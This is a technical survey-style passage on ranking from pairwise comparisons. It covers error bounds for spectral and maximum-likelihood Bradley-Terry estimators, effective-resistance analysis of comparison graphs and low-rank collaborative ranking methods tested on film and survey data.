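Chen, Fan and colleagues prove the same error rate for the walk and for maximum likelihood with a quadratic penalty. They assume that $p$ is at least a large enough multiple of $\log n/n$ and that the range of the true scores stays fixed as $n$ grows. Both methods then estimate all the strengths, relative to the largest one, with an entrywise error of at most

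$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npL}}$$

for some constant $C$, except with a probability of order $n^{-5}$.

The denominator is the number of comparisons per item, and the numerator arises because the bound covers even the item with the largest error. With 1,000 items of nearly equal strength, $p = 0.02$ and $L = 5$, each item has about 100 comparisons. Each comparison contributes curvature of about 1/4, for a total of about 25, so a typical score has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. The largest of 1,000 normal errors is usually around 3.4 standard errors, or 0.7.

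In the theorem, the penalty strength $\lambda$ is of order $\sqrt{npL\log n}$ when $-\ell$ sums over all comparisons. The curvature of $-\ell$ is of order $npL$, so the penalty shrinks the scores by a fraction of order $\sqrt{\log n/(npL)}$. This bias is of the same order as the random error, so it does not change the rate, but it can still matter in a finite sample.

The rate leads directly to a result about finding the best $K$ items. Number the items from strongest to weakest, and let $\Delta_K = (\pi_K - \pi_{K+1})/\pi_1$ be the relative gap at the cut-off. If no estimated strength is wrong by as much as half this gap, every item in the top $K$ stays above every item outside it. Requiring the error bound to be below $\Delta_K/2$ and rearranging gives

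$$\frac{n^2pL}{2} \ \ge\ c\,\frac{n\log n}{\Delta_K^2}$$

comparisons in total, for some constant $c$. Halving the gap quadruples the requirement. Chen and Suh had already proved in 2015 that no ranking method can succeed reliably with fewer comparisons than this order, so both methods are optimal up to a constant factor. An average error bound wouldn't have been enough, because a single misjudged item near the cut-off spoils the top $K$.

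The result for the walk extends earlier work to sparser data. According to Chen, Fan and colleagues, the analysis in *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* required $p$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. Ignoring constants, this means about 83 opponents per item when $n$ is 1,000, compared with about 7 under the newer result.

In simulations with 200 items, the walk and penalised likelihood had very similar entrywise errors. These errors depended almost entirely on the total number of comparisons, not on how they were divided between more pairs and more repeats. But the strengths in these tests varied only from 0.5 to 1. If the scores have range $\kappa$, the proven error bound grows by a factor of $e^{\kappa}$ for the walk and $e^{2\kappa}$ for penalised likelihood, and both bounds require denser graphs. The paper leaves open whether factors this large are necessary.

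A wide range of scores need not make a ranking harder. Suppose the aim is to find five items of strength 10 among 94 items of strength 5 and one hopeless item. The hopeless item hardly matters because it accounts for only about one in a hundred of any other item's comparisons. If the other items are instead five of strength 5 and 90 hopeless ones, about nine-tenths of each stronger item's comparisons have a nearly certain outcome. The paper's measure of information per comparison falls by a factor of ten, from 0.118 to 0.012.

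### The leave-one-out argument

The average error is relatively easy to bound, but the error on any one item could be much larger. In the example with 100 comparisons per item, the squared errors sum to about $1{,}000 \times 0.04 = 40$. In principle a single item could account for all of that, with an error of 6.3, so the proof has to show that the error is spread across items.

For the walk, let $P$ and $q$ be the observed transition matrix and its stationary distribution, and let $P^*$ and $q^*$ be the same quantities with every win share equal to its true probability. Since neither distribution changes after a step of its own walk, the error for any item $m$ is

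$$q_m - q^*_m = \sum_j q^*_j\,(P_{jm}-P^*_{jm}) \;+\; (q_m-q^*_m)P_{mm} \;+\; \sum_{j\neq m}(q_j-q^*_j)P_{jm}.$$

The first term is a sum of the random fluctuations in $m$'s own results, with fixed weights. It includes about $npL$ independent outcomes, and a standard inequality for such sums gives the desired rate, including the factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ needed for the bound to hold for all items at once.

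The second term is $m$'s own error multiplied by the probability of staying at $m$. That probability is below 1 by a fixed margin, so we can move the term to the left-hand side, which introduces a constant factor.

The third term, a weighted sum of the other items' errors, is the hard one. One would expect the positive and negative errors to largely cancel, but the usual inequalities don't apply because they require the weights to be independent of the errors. The weights $P_{jm}$ come from $m$'s results, which also helped determine the other items' estimates.

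The remedy is to invent a second walk for each item $m$. It replaces every transition probability into or out of $m$ with its expected value, averaging over whether each link exists as well as over who wins. All other transitions stay as observed. The stationary distribution of this walk, $q^{(m)}$, is independent of $m$'s results. The proof then splits each of the other items' errors into two parts:

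$$q_j - q^*_j = \big(q_j - q^{(m)}_j\big) + \big(q^{(m)}_j - q^*_j\big).$$

The second part is independent of the weights $P_{jm}$, so the usual inequalities now apply to its weighted sum. The first part is small because the two walks differ only in the transitions that involve one item. Chen, Fan and colleagues make this precise by bounding how much a stationary distribution can change when its transition matrix changes.

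Adding the pieces gives a bound on $m$'s error that still contains the largest error over all items, multiplied by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n/(np)}$. If $np$ is a large enough multiple of $\log n$, this factor is small, and the term can move to the left-hand side as well, which leaves the stated rate. Only the proof uses the $n$ extra walks, so nobody has to compute them.

The penalised likelihood has no such linear equation, so the proof follows an imaginary run of gradient descent that starts at the true scores. After $n^5$ steps, the run is close enough to the penalised estimate. For each item $m$, the proof also follows a companion run, on an objective that replaces every term involving $m$ with its expected value. By induction, each companion run stays near the main run, and its score for $m$ stays near the true score. The main run's score for $m$ must therefore be near the true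 score too.

### Equal rates, unequal constants

Two methods with the same rate can still need different amounts of data. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, work out the leading constants for the same random design. If $\Delta$ is the score gap between the $k$-th and the next item, maximum likelihood recovers the top $k$ exactly when

$$npL\,\Delta^2 > 2.001\,V(\kappa)\Big(\sqrt{\log k}+\sqrt{\log(n-k)}\Big)^2.$$

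The condition for the walk has the same form, but with $V(\kappa)$ replaced by $\overline V(\kappa)$, which is larger unless the score range $\kappa$ is zero. No method can improve on $V(\kappa)$.

In the formula, $V(\kappa)/(npL)$ acts as the variance of an estimated score. The most underestimated of the top $k$ items falls about $\sqrt{2\log k}$ standard errors below its true score, while the most overestimated of the others rises about $\sqrt{2\log(n-k)}$ above its own. The gap in true scores between the two groups has to exceed the sum of these errors. For nearly equal scores, $V$ is about 4, the reciprocal of the curvature of one comparison. Finding the top 10 of 1,000 items across a gap of 0.5 then takes about 550 comparisons per item, or 275,000 in all, since each comparison involves two items.

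Few applications need a perfect top $k$, so the paper also studies partial recovery, where the loss is the number of items on the wrong side of the cut-off, divided by $2k$. If one wrong item enters a top 10, it displaces a right one, so the loss is 2/20, or 0.1. The loss falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, and faster for maximum likelihood, again because $V(\kappa)$ is smaller than $\overline V(\kappa)$.

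The weights in the walk's equation explain the difference. Weighting each result by $q_i+q_j$ does no harm when all strengths are equal, but otherwise it gives some results more influence than their information justifies. Suppose half of an item's opponents match it in strength and the other half are stronger by one unit of score. If the opponents' scores are known, the variance of the walk's estimate is about 10% larger than that of maximum likelihood. If the stronger half are ahead by two units instead, it is 56% larger.

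The earlier simulations found almost identical rankings because Chen, Fan and colleagues gave every top item one strength and every other item a second, similar strength in their ranking experiment. Chen, Gao and Zhang show that this set-up behaves like $\kappa = 0$ in large samples, the only case where the constants agree. In their own simulations with other patterns of scores, maximum likelihood always did better, usually by a clear margin. They also prove that maximum likelihood achieves the optimal entrywise rate without a penalty term, which the earlier paper had left open.

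### Comparison graphs as electrical networks

Real comparisons are seldom sampled uniformly at random. Tennis players face opponents from their own era, and popular items get most of the votes. Negahban and colleagues had already given a bound for general graphs, in which the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of a measure of overall connectivity. But because that measure is a single number for the whole graph, the bound does not reflect that some score gaps are much easier to estimate than others.

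A more detailed account treats the comparison graph as an electrical network. Each comparison is a wire between two items, with a conductance (the reciprocal of resistance) equal to its curvature $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$ at the true gap $x$. The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ is the voltage needed to push one unit of current from $i$ to $j$ through the whole network. As in any circuit, resistances add along a chain, and conductances add across parallel routes.

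This resistance is the approximate variance of the estimated gap between $i$ and $j$. The Hessian of $-\ell$ at the true scores, written $H$, is the matrix that describes the network. Its off-diagonal entries are minus the total conductances between pairs, and each row sums to zero. A single Newton step from the true scores gives the linearised estimate, whose error is $H^{\dagger}g$. Here $g$ lists each item's observed wins minus its expected wins, and $H^\dagger$ is the inverse of $H$ on centred vectors. The covariance matrix of $g$ is $H$ itself, so the variance of the gap is

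$$(e_i-e_j)^\top H^\dagger H H^\dagger (e_i-e_j) = (e_i-e_j)^\top H^\dagger (e_i-e_j) = R_{ij},$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

We can check this with the three-item tournament. At the fitted scores, the four comparisons between A and C have a total conductance of 0.891. The four between A and B have 0.971, as do the four between B and C, so the route from A to C through B has 0.971/2, or 0.486. The two parallel routes together have a conductance of 1.377, and so a resistance of 0.726. The square root of that resistance is 0.85, which matches the standard error found earlier from the curvature.

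Indirect comparisons are therefore informative, but less so as the chain gets longer. In a well-connected graph with at most one comparison per pair, the resistance depends mostly on how many opponents the two items have. For equally strong items with $d_i$ and $d_j$ opponents, it is close to $4(1/d_i + 1/d_j)$. If each item has twenty opponents, the standard error of their estimated score difference is about 0.63.

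### An error bound for every pair

The linearised estimate is only an approximation to the maximum-likelihood estimate. In their October 2026 paper on general comparison graphs, Han and colleagues bound the difference using the spectral gap $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of $H$, which is small when few comparisons hold the graph together. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-n^{-2}$, every pair satisfies

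$$\big|(\hat\theta_i-\hat\theta_j)-(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big| \ \le\ C\left(\sqrt{e^{\kappa}R_{ij}\log n}+\frac{e^{\kappa}(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}\right).$$

The first term is specific to the pair, and the second describes the graph as a whole. The theorem holds for large $n$ when the score range is bounded and the spectral gap grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. Adding comparisons never raises a resistance or lowers the spectral gap, so it cannot make either term worse.

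The proof first replaces the log-likelihood with a version whose curvature stays above a fixed level even for very large score gaps. It then takes a single Newton step from the true scores, instead of following an algorithm over many steps. This step cancels the linear part of the error, and the remainder depends on squared errors, which are smaller. A bound on how voltages spread through the network limits the effect of this remainder on any pair. Finally, the maximiser of the modified function lies where the two functions coincide, so it is the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate.

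For random designs with unequal probabilities, the result takes a simple form. Suppose the study links $i$ and $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, and let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest of these probabilities. If $np_{\min}$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$, the largest error over all pairs is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{np_{\min}}}+\frac{(\log n)^2}{np_{\min}},$$

which goes to zero. The other probabilities can be as large and as uneven as the designer likes. Earlier theorems for uneven designs limited the imbalance between items or imposed conditions that were hard to check.

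The requirement exceeds the connectivity threshold by a factor of $\log n$, and the estimates can converge slowly. In one simulation, Han and colleagues drew scores from a range three units wide and compared each linked pair once. With 2,048 items and about 34 opponents per item, the largest error in an estimated score gap averaged 4.08, more than the range of the scores. With 16,384 items and 96 opponents each, it still averaged 2.31.

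### When a confidence interval is reliable

If the linearised error dominates, the estimated gap is approximately normal with variance $R_{ij}$, and $\pm 1.96\sqrt{R_{ij}}$ gives a 95% confidence interval. An analyst can calculate $R_{ij}$ from the fitted scores. Han and colleagues prove that this works for a pair chosen in advance if

$$\lambda_2^2\,R_{ij}\ \text{ grows faster than }\ (\log n)^4.$$

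The condition can also fail because a pair has too much data. A very small $R_{ij}$ makes the interval very narrow, and the remainder may then be large relative to the interval's width.

Their example has two items that each meet all $n-2$ others $L$ times but never meet each other. With scores of $\log 2$ and $-\log 2$ for the two and zero for the rest, the error in the gap between them is approximately

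$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{(n-2)L}}\,Z+\frac{3}{4L},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The second part is a bias. Each of the other items has only $2L$ comparisons, and the curve of the logistic function turns the noise in their scores into a systematic error, which having more opponents doesn't average away. For $n = 2{,}048$ and $L = 100$ the standard error is 0.0066 and the bias 0.0075, so a nominal 95% interval covers the truth only about 80% of the time. The estimate itself is excellent, and only the claimed precision is wrong.

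A simulation with 8,192 items showed the same effect in a random design. Giving 20 items far more opponents than the rest cut their average error from 0.34 to 0.039, but the coverage of their intervals fell substantially. Coverage for the other items stayed close to 95%.

But the theorem's bound on the remainder can be much too pessimistic. Han and colleagues took the network of 124,005 professional tennis matches among 1,076 players from 1980 to 2024 and simulated new results from the fitted scores. Each player had between 21 and 1,503 matches. In this network $1/\lambda_2$ is 0.494, so $(\log n)^2/\lambda_2$ is about 24, nearly five times the range of scores, even before multiplying by $e^\kappa$. Yet for nine selected pairs, the actual remainder averaged only 2% to 10% of the standard error. The 95% intervals for these pairs contained the true value in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations, although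 four of the pairs had never played each other.

### Two groups joined by one pair

A small design shows how the resistance can guide the choice of comparisons. It has two groups of 50 items, all equally strong. People compare every pair within each group once, which makes 2,450 comparisons. The only link between the groups is one pair, the bridge, which people compare 20 times.

With equal strengths, each comparison has a conductance of 1/4, or a resistance of 4. Between two items in a fully linked group of 50, the effective resistance is $4\times 2/50 = 0.16$. The linearised standard error of a gap within a group is therefore 0.40. For two items in different groups, neither of them on the bridge, the current has to cross the first group, the bridge and the second group:

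$$R = 0.16 + \frac{4}{20} + 0.16 = 0.52,$$

which gives a standard error of 0.72. The bridge accounts for 0.20 of this variance, although it has fewer than 1% of the comparisons.

| Design | Extra comparisons | Standard error within a group | Standard error across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 20 more on the same bridge | 20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| One each on 20 separate new cross-group pairs | 20 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
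| Every within-group pair compared once more | 2,450 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The figures are for items that take part in no cross-group comparison. Doubling the within-group comparisons, which adds 2,450, lowers the cross-group variance by 0.16, while adding 20 comparisons on the bridge lowers it by 0.10. Each added bridge comparison is therefore about 77 times as effective. Spreading the 20 over new cross-group pairs lowers the variance more than either option, because the groups are no longer linked only through the same two items, but it doesn't improve the estimates of gaps within a group.

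These calculations are linearised, and the theorem does not support them for this graph because its bound is too large to control the remainder. The spectral gap of the original design is only about 0.11 and $(\log 100)^2$ is about 21, so the bound is about 190 even with its constants set to 1.

In this case, however, we can check the approximation directly at the weakest link. No other route joins the groups, so the estimated gap between the two bridge items depends only on their own 20 comparisons. If one of them wins $W$ times, the estimate is $\log(W/(20-W))$. If we exclude the outcomes where one item wins all 20, which have a probability of about two in a million, the exact standard deviation of this estimate is 0.47, while the linearised value is 0.45. The approximation slightly understates the uncertainty with 20 comparisons, and it would be less accurate with three or four.

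## Users who disagree: fitting a low-rank table of scores

In the three-item tournament, the results ran in a cycle that no single list of scores could reproduce. Users with different preferences can produce such a cycle even if each of them follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose there are three equally large groups with these scores:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
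| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Groups 1 and 3 choose A over B 88% of the time and group 2 does so 2% of the time, so A wins 59% of comparisons with B. Similarly, B wins 59% against C, and C wins 59% against A. If people compare all pairs equally often, the three items have the same number of wins, and the maximum-likelihood estimate gives them the same score. The predicted probability is therefore 50% for every pair, although each user picks the same item in a given pair at least 88% of the time.

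Fitting each user separately avoids this problem but requires far too many comparisons. With 100 items, a user's comparison graph is probably disconnected with fewer than about 230 random comparisons. A standard error of 0.5 per score requires about 16 comparisons per item, or 800 per user, because each comparison adds curvature of at most 1/4. For 1,000 users, the total is 800,000 comparisons.

The table above suggests a compromise. Its three rows add up to zero, so the first two determine the third, and the rank is 2. Two patterns of scores therefore describe everyone in the groups, however many people there are.

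### Counting the unknowns

For 1,000 users and 100 items, low rank greatly reduces the 99,000 free numbers of a centred score matrix. If the rank is 3, we can write the matrix as $UV^\top$ with three columns in each factor. $U$ has 3,000 entries. Each column of $V$ sums to zero and so has 99 free entries, which makes 297. Multiplying $U$ by an invertible 3 × 3 matrix and $V$ by the matching inverse leaves the scores unchanged, so 9 of these numbers are redundant. That leaves

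$$3{,}000 + 297 - 9 = 3{,}288$$

free numbers, a thirtieth of the original count. At rank 10 there are 10,890.

A new user adds only three unknowns, and the other users' answers supply the item patterns in $V$. If those patterns were already known, estimating the three unknowns would be an ordinary logistic regression, and 20 answers would be enough for at least a rough fit.

### What low rank assumes about people

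Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, justify the low-rank assumption by supposing that preferences depend on a few factors, such as quality, price and aesthetics. Each item has $r$ features, each user has $r$ weights, and a user's score for an item is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. Users may weigh the features differently, even with opposite signs, but an item's features are the same for everyone. Nobody has to name or measure the features, because the fit estimates them from the users' answers.

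This covers more cases than it may seem to. A population with $r$ types of user has rank at most $r$. Users who each prefer a particular level of sweetness also fit. If user $u$ likes level $t_u$ best and item $i$ has level $x_i$, a natural score is

$$-(x_i-t_u)^2 = -x_i^2 + 2t_ux_i - t_u^2 .$$

The last term is the same for all items, so it cancels from every comparison. The other two terms combine the patterns $x_i^2$ and $x_i$, so the rank is at most 2.

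The low-rank assumption fails when people have reasons they don't share. One user is allergic to peanuts, and another loves a film because it was shot in her home town. Each such reason can add its own pattern to the table. If every user had an independent quirk for every item, the rank would be as high as the table allows, and other people's answers wouldn't help predict those quirks.

Low rank alone is also not enough. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Lu and Negahban, 2014) gives the example of a table that is zero except for one +1 and one −1 in the same row. Its rank is 1, but random sampling will almost certainly miss the nonzero entries. In a table of 1,000 users and 100 items, only 197 of the 4,950 pairs include either of the two items with nonzero scores. If the user in that row answers 20 random questions, on average fewer than one will involve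 either item, and nobody else's answers help. Theorems therefore assume a limit on the table's largest entry or require incoherence, which means that the table's information is spread over its rows and columns.

### A convex programme that bounds prediction error

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, studied both a convex and a factored method for this problem. For each answer, let $z$ be the score of the chosen item minus the score of the rejected one, both taken from that user's row. The convex method minimises the sum of a loss $\phi(z)$ over all answers, subject to

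$$\lVert\Theta\rVert_* \le \sqrt{\tau d_1d_2}$$

for $d_1$ users and $d_2$ items. A rank-$r$ table with entries between $-C$ and $C$ satisfies this limit when $\tau = C^2r$, so $\tau$ restricts the rank and the size of the scores together. With the logistic loss $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the method is maximum likelihood under a nuclear-norm limit.

The guarantee concerns the risk $R(\Theta)$, the expected loss on a new answer, averaged over all users and all pairs of items. If the study collects $m$ answers on average, the estimate $\hat\Theta$ satisfies

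$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat\Theta) \ \le\ \min_{\Theta} R(\Theta) + C'b\,\sqrt{\frac{\tau(d_1+d_2)}{m}}\,\log(d_1+d_2),$$

where the minimum runs over tables within the limit and $C'$ is a constant. The factor $b$ measures uneven sampling, since no combination of user and item may appear more than $b$ times as often as the average. The ratio under the root compares the number of unknowns, roughly $r(d_1+d_2)$, with the number of answers.

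Park and colleagues conclude that each user needs to answer about $r(1+d_2/d_1)\log^2(d_1+d_2)$ questions. They also prove that any method needs at least on the order of $r(1+d_2/d_1)$. For 1,000 users, 100 items and rank 3, with the constants set to 1, these formulas give 162 and 3.3 questions per user. The two differ only by the squared logarithm, so the theorem shows how the requirement scales but would be a poor guide to the size of an actual survey.

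A small excess risk does not guarantee accurate scores. With the logistic loss, the excess risk is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true and estimated answer probabilities. Estimating a score gap of 1 when the true gap is 0 gives a divergence of 0.12, but estimating 6 when the true gap is 5 gives only 0.0025, because both gaps make the outcome nearly certain. This makes excess risk a reasonable measure for predicting choices but a poor guide to the accuracy of the scores.

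### Alternating between users and items

For the Netflix data, the convex programme would have about 8 billion variables. For large datasets, Park and colleagues therefore switch to the factored problem and minimise

$$\sum_{\text{answers}} \phi\big(U_u\cdot(V_i-V_j)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert U\rVert_F^2+\lVert V\rVert_F^2\big),$$

where user $u$ chose $i$ over $j$, and $U_u$, $V_i$ and $V_j$ are rows of the factors. Their preferred loss is the squared hinge, $\phi(z)=\max(0,1-z)^2$. It is zero once the chosen item leads by at least 1, and it rises to 1 for a tie and to 4 if the chosen item trails by 1. The resulting scores give each user a ranking but no choice probabilities.

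The objective is convex in either factor while the other stays fixed. Each of these smaller problems is a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, so the method has the name AltSVM, for alternating support vector machine. One round works as follows:

1. Hold $U$ fixed and update $V$. This is a single large problem, because every item appears in many users' answers.
2. Hold $V$ fixed and update $U$. This splits into a separate problem for each user, with only $r$ unknowns.

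To solve them, the algorithm keeps one non-negative weight per answer. It picks an answer at random, finds the best value for its weight with the others fixed, and adjusts the affected vectors. An item step changes only $V_i$ and $V_j$, and a user step changes only $U_u$, so the work per step is proportional to $r$. Several processors can run at once without coordinating, since two of them rarely change the same vector at the same time. On a dataset of a million film ratings, the running time fell from 963 seconds on one core to 111 seconds on sixteen.

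If each half of a round is solved exactly, the objective never rises, but alternation may not reach a global minimum. In the one-number example with $(u,v)$, alternation that starts at $(0,0)$ stays there, because the best $u$ for $v=0$ is zero.

### What the film data showed

Park and colleagues inferred all the comparisons in their tests from film ratings. They treated the film a user had rated higher as the preferred one and dropped ties. The three larger datasets were MovieLens 1M (6,040 users and 3,900 films), MovieLens 10M (71,567 and 10,681) and Netflix (about 480,000 and 17,000). For each user, the algorithms trained on 20, 50 or 100 ratings and ranked the rest.

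The table gives NDCG@10, which compares the top ten of a predicted ranking with the best possible top ten. It gives more weight to higher places and equals 1 for a perfect list. CofiRank and LCR are earlier methods that use the ratings themselves. "One list" is the same algorithm with identical factors for all users, so everyone gets the same ranking.

| Dataset | Ratings per user | AltSVM, squared hinge | AltSVM, logistic | One list | CofiRank | LCR |
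|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 20 | 0.731 | 0.713 | 0.750 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
| | 50 | 0.771 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.708 |
| | 100 | 0.790 | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.733 | 0.715 |
| MovieLens 10M | 20 | 0.706 | 0.703 | 0.726 | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| | 50 | 0.751 | 0.712 | 0.718 | 0.698 | 0.694 |
| | 100 | 0.769 | 0.729 | 0.710 | 0.675 | 0.690 |
| Netflix | 20 | 0.713 | – | 0.761 | 0.662 | – |
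| | 50 | 0.764 | – | 0.764 | 0.653 | – |
| | 100 | 0.801 | – | 0.766 | 0.639 | – |

With 20 ratings per user, a single list for all users beat every personalised method on all three datasets. Personal scores were clearly better by 50 ratings on MovieLens and by 100 on Netflix. Results also depended on the choice of loss, and the logistic version, which corresponds to the Bradley-Terry model, beat the single list in only one of six tests.

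Fifty ratings can produce up to 1,225 comparisons, so the algorithm had many more comparisons than the "ratings per user" column suggests. When the researchers gave it only as many comparisons as ratings, choosing those with the largest rating differences, it beat the single list in three of nine tests. Comparisons made from ratings also never contradict each other. If a user rated film A above B and B above C, then A also beats C, whereas a person asked about each pair separately might choose C over A.

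In a further test, the researchers counted a film as relevant if the user had rated it at all, which allows about half a million comparisons per user. With a sample of 2,000 comparisons per user, 17% of the films in AltSVM's top ten were relevant, compared with 19% for RobiRank, a competing method. AltSVM needed 5,000 to overtake RobiRank, reaching 22%.

The theorem for the convex programme does not apply to the factored algorithm. Alternation may not reach a global minimum, and Park and colleagues do not prove that it converges. The theorem also requires a loss whose slope never exceeds 1, but the slope of the squared hinge grows without limit as the chosen item's score falls further below the other item's. The experiments do not compare the convex and factored solutions on the same data.

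### Penalised likelihood and the error in the scores

Estimating the scores themselves requires a different kind of bound. Lu and Negahban (2014) gave one for pairwise answers, and they describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of a collaborative ranking algorithm under a natural observation model. *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu, 2018) extends the approach to users who each rank $k$ items. In its model, user $u$ picks item $i$ as the best with probability proportional to $e^{\Theta_{ui}}$, then picks the best of the remaining items in the same way until all $k$ are ranked. For two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

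The estimator minimises

$$L(\Theta)+\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert_*$$

over tables whose rows sum to zero and whose entries lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Here $L$ is the negative log-likelihood divided by $kd_1$, and $\alpha$ is the largest gap between two true scores of the same user. If the true table $\Theta^*$ has rank $r$ and $\lambda$ is suitably chosen, then with high probability

$$\frac{\lVert\hat\Theta-\Theta^*\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_1d_2}} \ \le\ C e^{6\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r\big(d_1\log d+d_2(\log d)^2\big)}{kd_1}}, \qquad d=\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}.$$

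The left side is the root-mean-square error over all cells of the table. On the right, $kd_1$ is the total number of items that users have placed in their rankings. The numerator is the number of unknowns, about $r(d_1+d_2)$, with some logarithms that come from the proof. The bound halves if users rank four times as many items, or if the table's rank $r$ is divided by four. The theorem requires each user to rank at least 24 items.

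The proof has to deal with a likelihood that is flat in most directions. With fewer answers than cells, an analyst can change many cells without affecting the probability of any observed answer. The nuclear norm makes most of these changes irrelevant. Let $\Delta=\hat\Theta-\Theta^*$ be the error. The estimate has an objective no higher than the true table's, which limits how far $L$ can rise between them. If $\lambda$ is at least twice the largest singular value of the gradient of $L$ at $\Theta^*$, the error must also be close to low rank, with $\lVert\Delta\rVert_* \le 4\sqrt{2r}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_F$. For errors of this kind that are not concentrated in a few cells, Oh and colleagues show that $L$ does curve upwards. Together, these facts give

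$$\frac{e^{-4\alpha}}{48\,d_1d_2}\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2 \ \le\ \frac{3\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert_* \ \le\ 6\lambda\sqrt{2r}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_F .$$

Dividing by $\lVert\Delta\rVert_F$ leaves an error proportional to $e^{4\alpha}\lambda\sqrt r$. The required $\lambda$ contains another factor of $e^{2\alpha}$, which makes $e^{6\alpha}$ in all.

This factor is 403 for $\alpha=1$ and about $10^{13}$ for $\alpha=5$. Oh and colleagues regard it as a weakness of the analysis, because in simulations the error grew at most linearly with $\alpha$. The theorem's numerical constants also multiply the square root by more than five million at $\alpha=1$, so only the dependence on $r$, $k$ and the dimensions is informative.

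That dependence is nearly the best possible. To prove a lower bound, Oh and colleagues construct a large family of low-rank tables that are far apart but produce similar rankings, so that no method can reliably tell which one generated the data. When there are at least as many items as users, the error of any method on the worst table is at least of order

$$\alpha e^{-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{rd_2}{kd_1}},$$

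provided there are enough answers. For a fixed score range, this matches the upper bound up to logarithms. But the exponential factor now shrinks as $\alpha$ grows, whereas in the upper bound it rises. The two results together therefore leave the true effect of the score range open.

### Pairs that people never compare

The uniform sampling in these results is unrealistic for a shop that sells both cars and watches, since nobody would ask a customer to choose between the two. Negahban and colleagues allow the study to sample some pairs more often than others and some not at all. The sampling probabilities define a weighted comparison graph with a matrix $\mathcal{L}$, called its Laplacian, and the method penalises the nuclear norm of $\Theta\mathcal{L}^{1/2}$ instead of $\Theta$. For $n$ pairwise answers and a graph with $G$ separate parts, the main term of the error bound is

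$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_1}}\big\lVert(\hat\Theta-\Theta^*)\mathcal{L}^{1/2}\big\rVert_F \ \lesssim\ \Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\psi(2\alpha)}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{r\max(d_1,d_2-G)\log(2d)}{n}} .$$

The square of the left side is half the mean squared error in the estimated difference between two items' scores, for a random user and a pair drawn the way the study draws them. Pairs that the study never draws therefore don't affect this error.

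In this theorem $\alpha$ is the largest absolute score, so two scores can differ by up to $2\alpha$, and $\psi(2\alpha)=\sigma(2\alpha)(1-\sigma(2\alpha))$ is the curvature of the loss for a comparison at that gap. Its reciprocal is 9.5 for $\alpha=1$ and about 22,000 for $\alpha=5$. With 1,000 users, 100 items and rank 3, the square root alone is about 1.0 if each user answers 20 questions and about 0.32 if each answers 200. A lower bound again matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors and the score-range factor.

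Fitting the separate parts of the graph jointly improves the estimates. A customer's choices between cars help estimate the weights in that customer's row of $U$, which also apply to watches. When $G$ equal groups of items are fitted separately, the error bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt G$, but a joint fit avoids this growth. In simulations with 360 users, 360 items and 16,384 answers, the joint fit's error stayed roughly constant as the number of groups rose, while the error of the separate fits increased, though more slowly than the bound. The joint fit still can't determine whether a customer prefers a particular car to a particular watch, because the offset between the two groups remains arbitrary in every row.

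Negahban and colleagues also simulated a graph made of two groups of items joined by a single pair. The error on sampled pairs was about the same as when people compared all pairs equally often. The error over the whole table was much larger if the two groups had different average scores, as expected from the earlier design with a single bridge.

### How low is the rank of real preferences?

Negahban and colleagues compared three estimators on real data: the penalised one, a full table fitted without a penalty, and a single list of scores. They measured the likelihood each estimator gave to answers held back from the fit.

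The penalised fit succeeded most clearly on Food100, a dataset of 250,320 answers to questions about which of two dishes is more similar to a third. Each row of this table is a dish rather than a person. The penalised fit beat both alternatives, by the widest margin when training data were scarce.

For the Jester dataset, the researchers turned ratings of 100 jokes by 7,200 people into rankings. As in the film data, the single list did best when each person had ranked only a few jokes, and the penalised table did better when each had ranked more.

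In a 1997 poll on the Irish presidential election, 807 voters ranked all five candidates, and the analysis divided them into 60 groups by sex, marital status, class and location. The penalised table only tied with the single list. Its estimated rank was 4, the highest possible for five centred columns, so this example offers no evidence of low rank. The table was still useful for description because the patterns it showed included two main voting blocs, one for Mary McAleese and one for Adi Roche.

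### Average errors and an unproven algorithm

The bounds on the scores all limit the average error, so a few users' scores could still be badly wrong. Ruling this out requires a bound on the error in each entry, which needs other methods.

The bounds also apply only to the convex estimator, which Negahban and colleagues call slow. They say a factored version is straightforward to write, but they lack the tools to analyse it. In related problems, researchers first analysed the convex method, then gradient methods with a good starting point, and finally gradient methods from any starting point. Negahban and colleagues place their work on choice data at the first of these stages.

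The second stage came years later and only in part. *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data* (Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser, 2025) proves that gradient descent on a factored likelihood converges exponentially fast to the true table, even if each user compares only a few pairs. The paper reports that this is the first guarantee for the factored problem. The proof assumes noiseless data, in which the analyst sees each user's exact choice probability instead of a win or a loss, and a starting point already close to the true table. The usual way of finding such a point, a singular value decomposition of the observed entries, does not work with comparisons, but in simulations gradient descent seemed to work without one.

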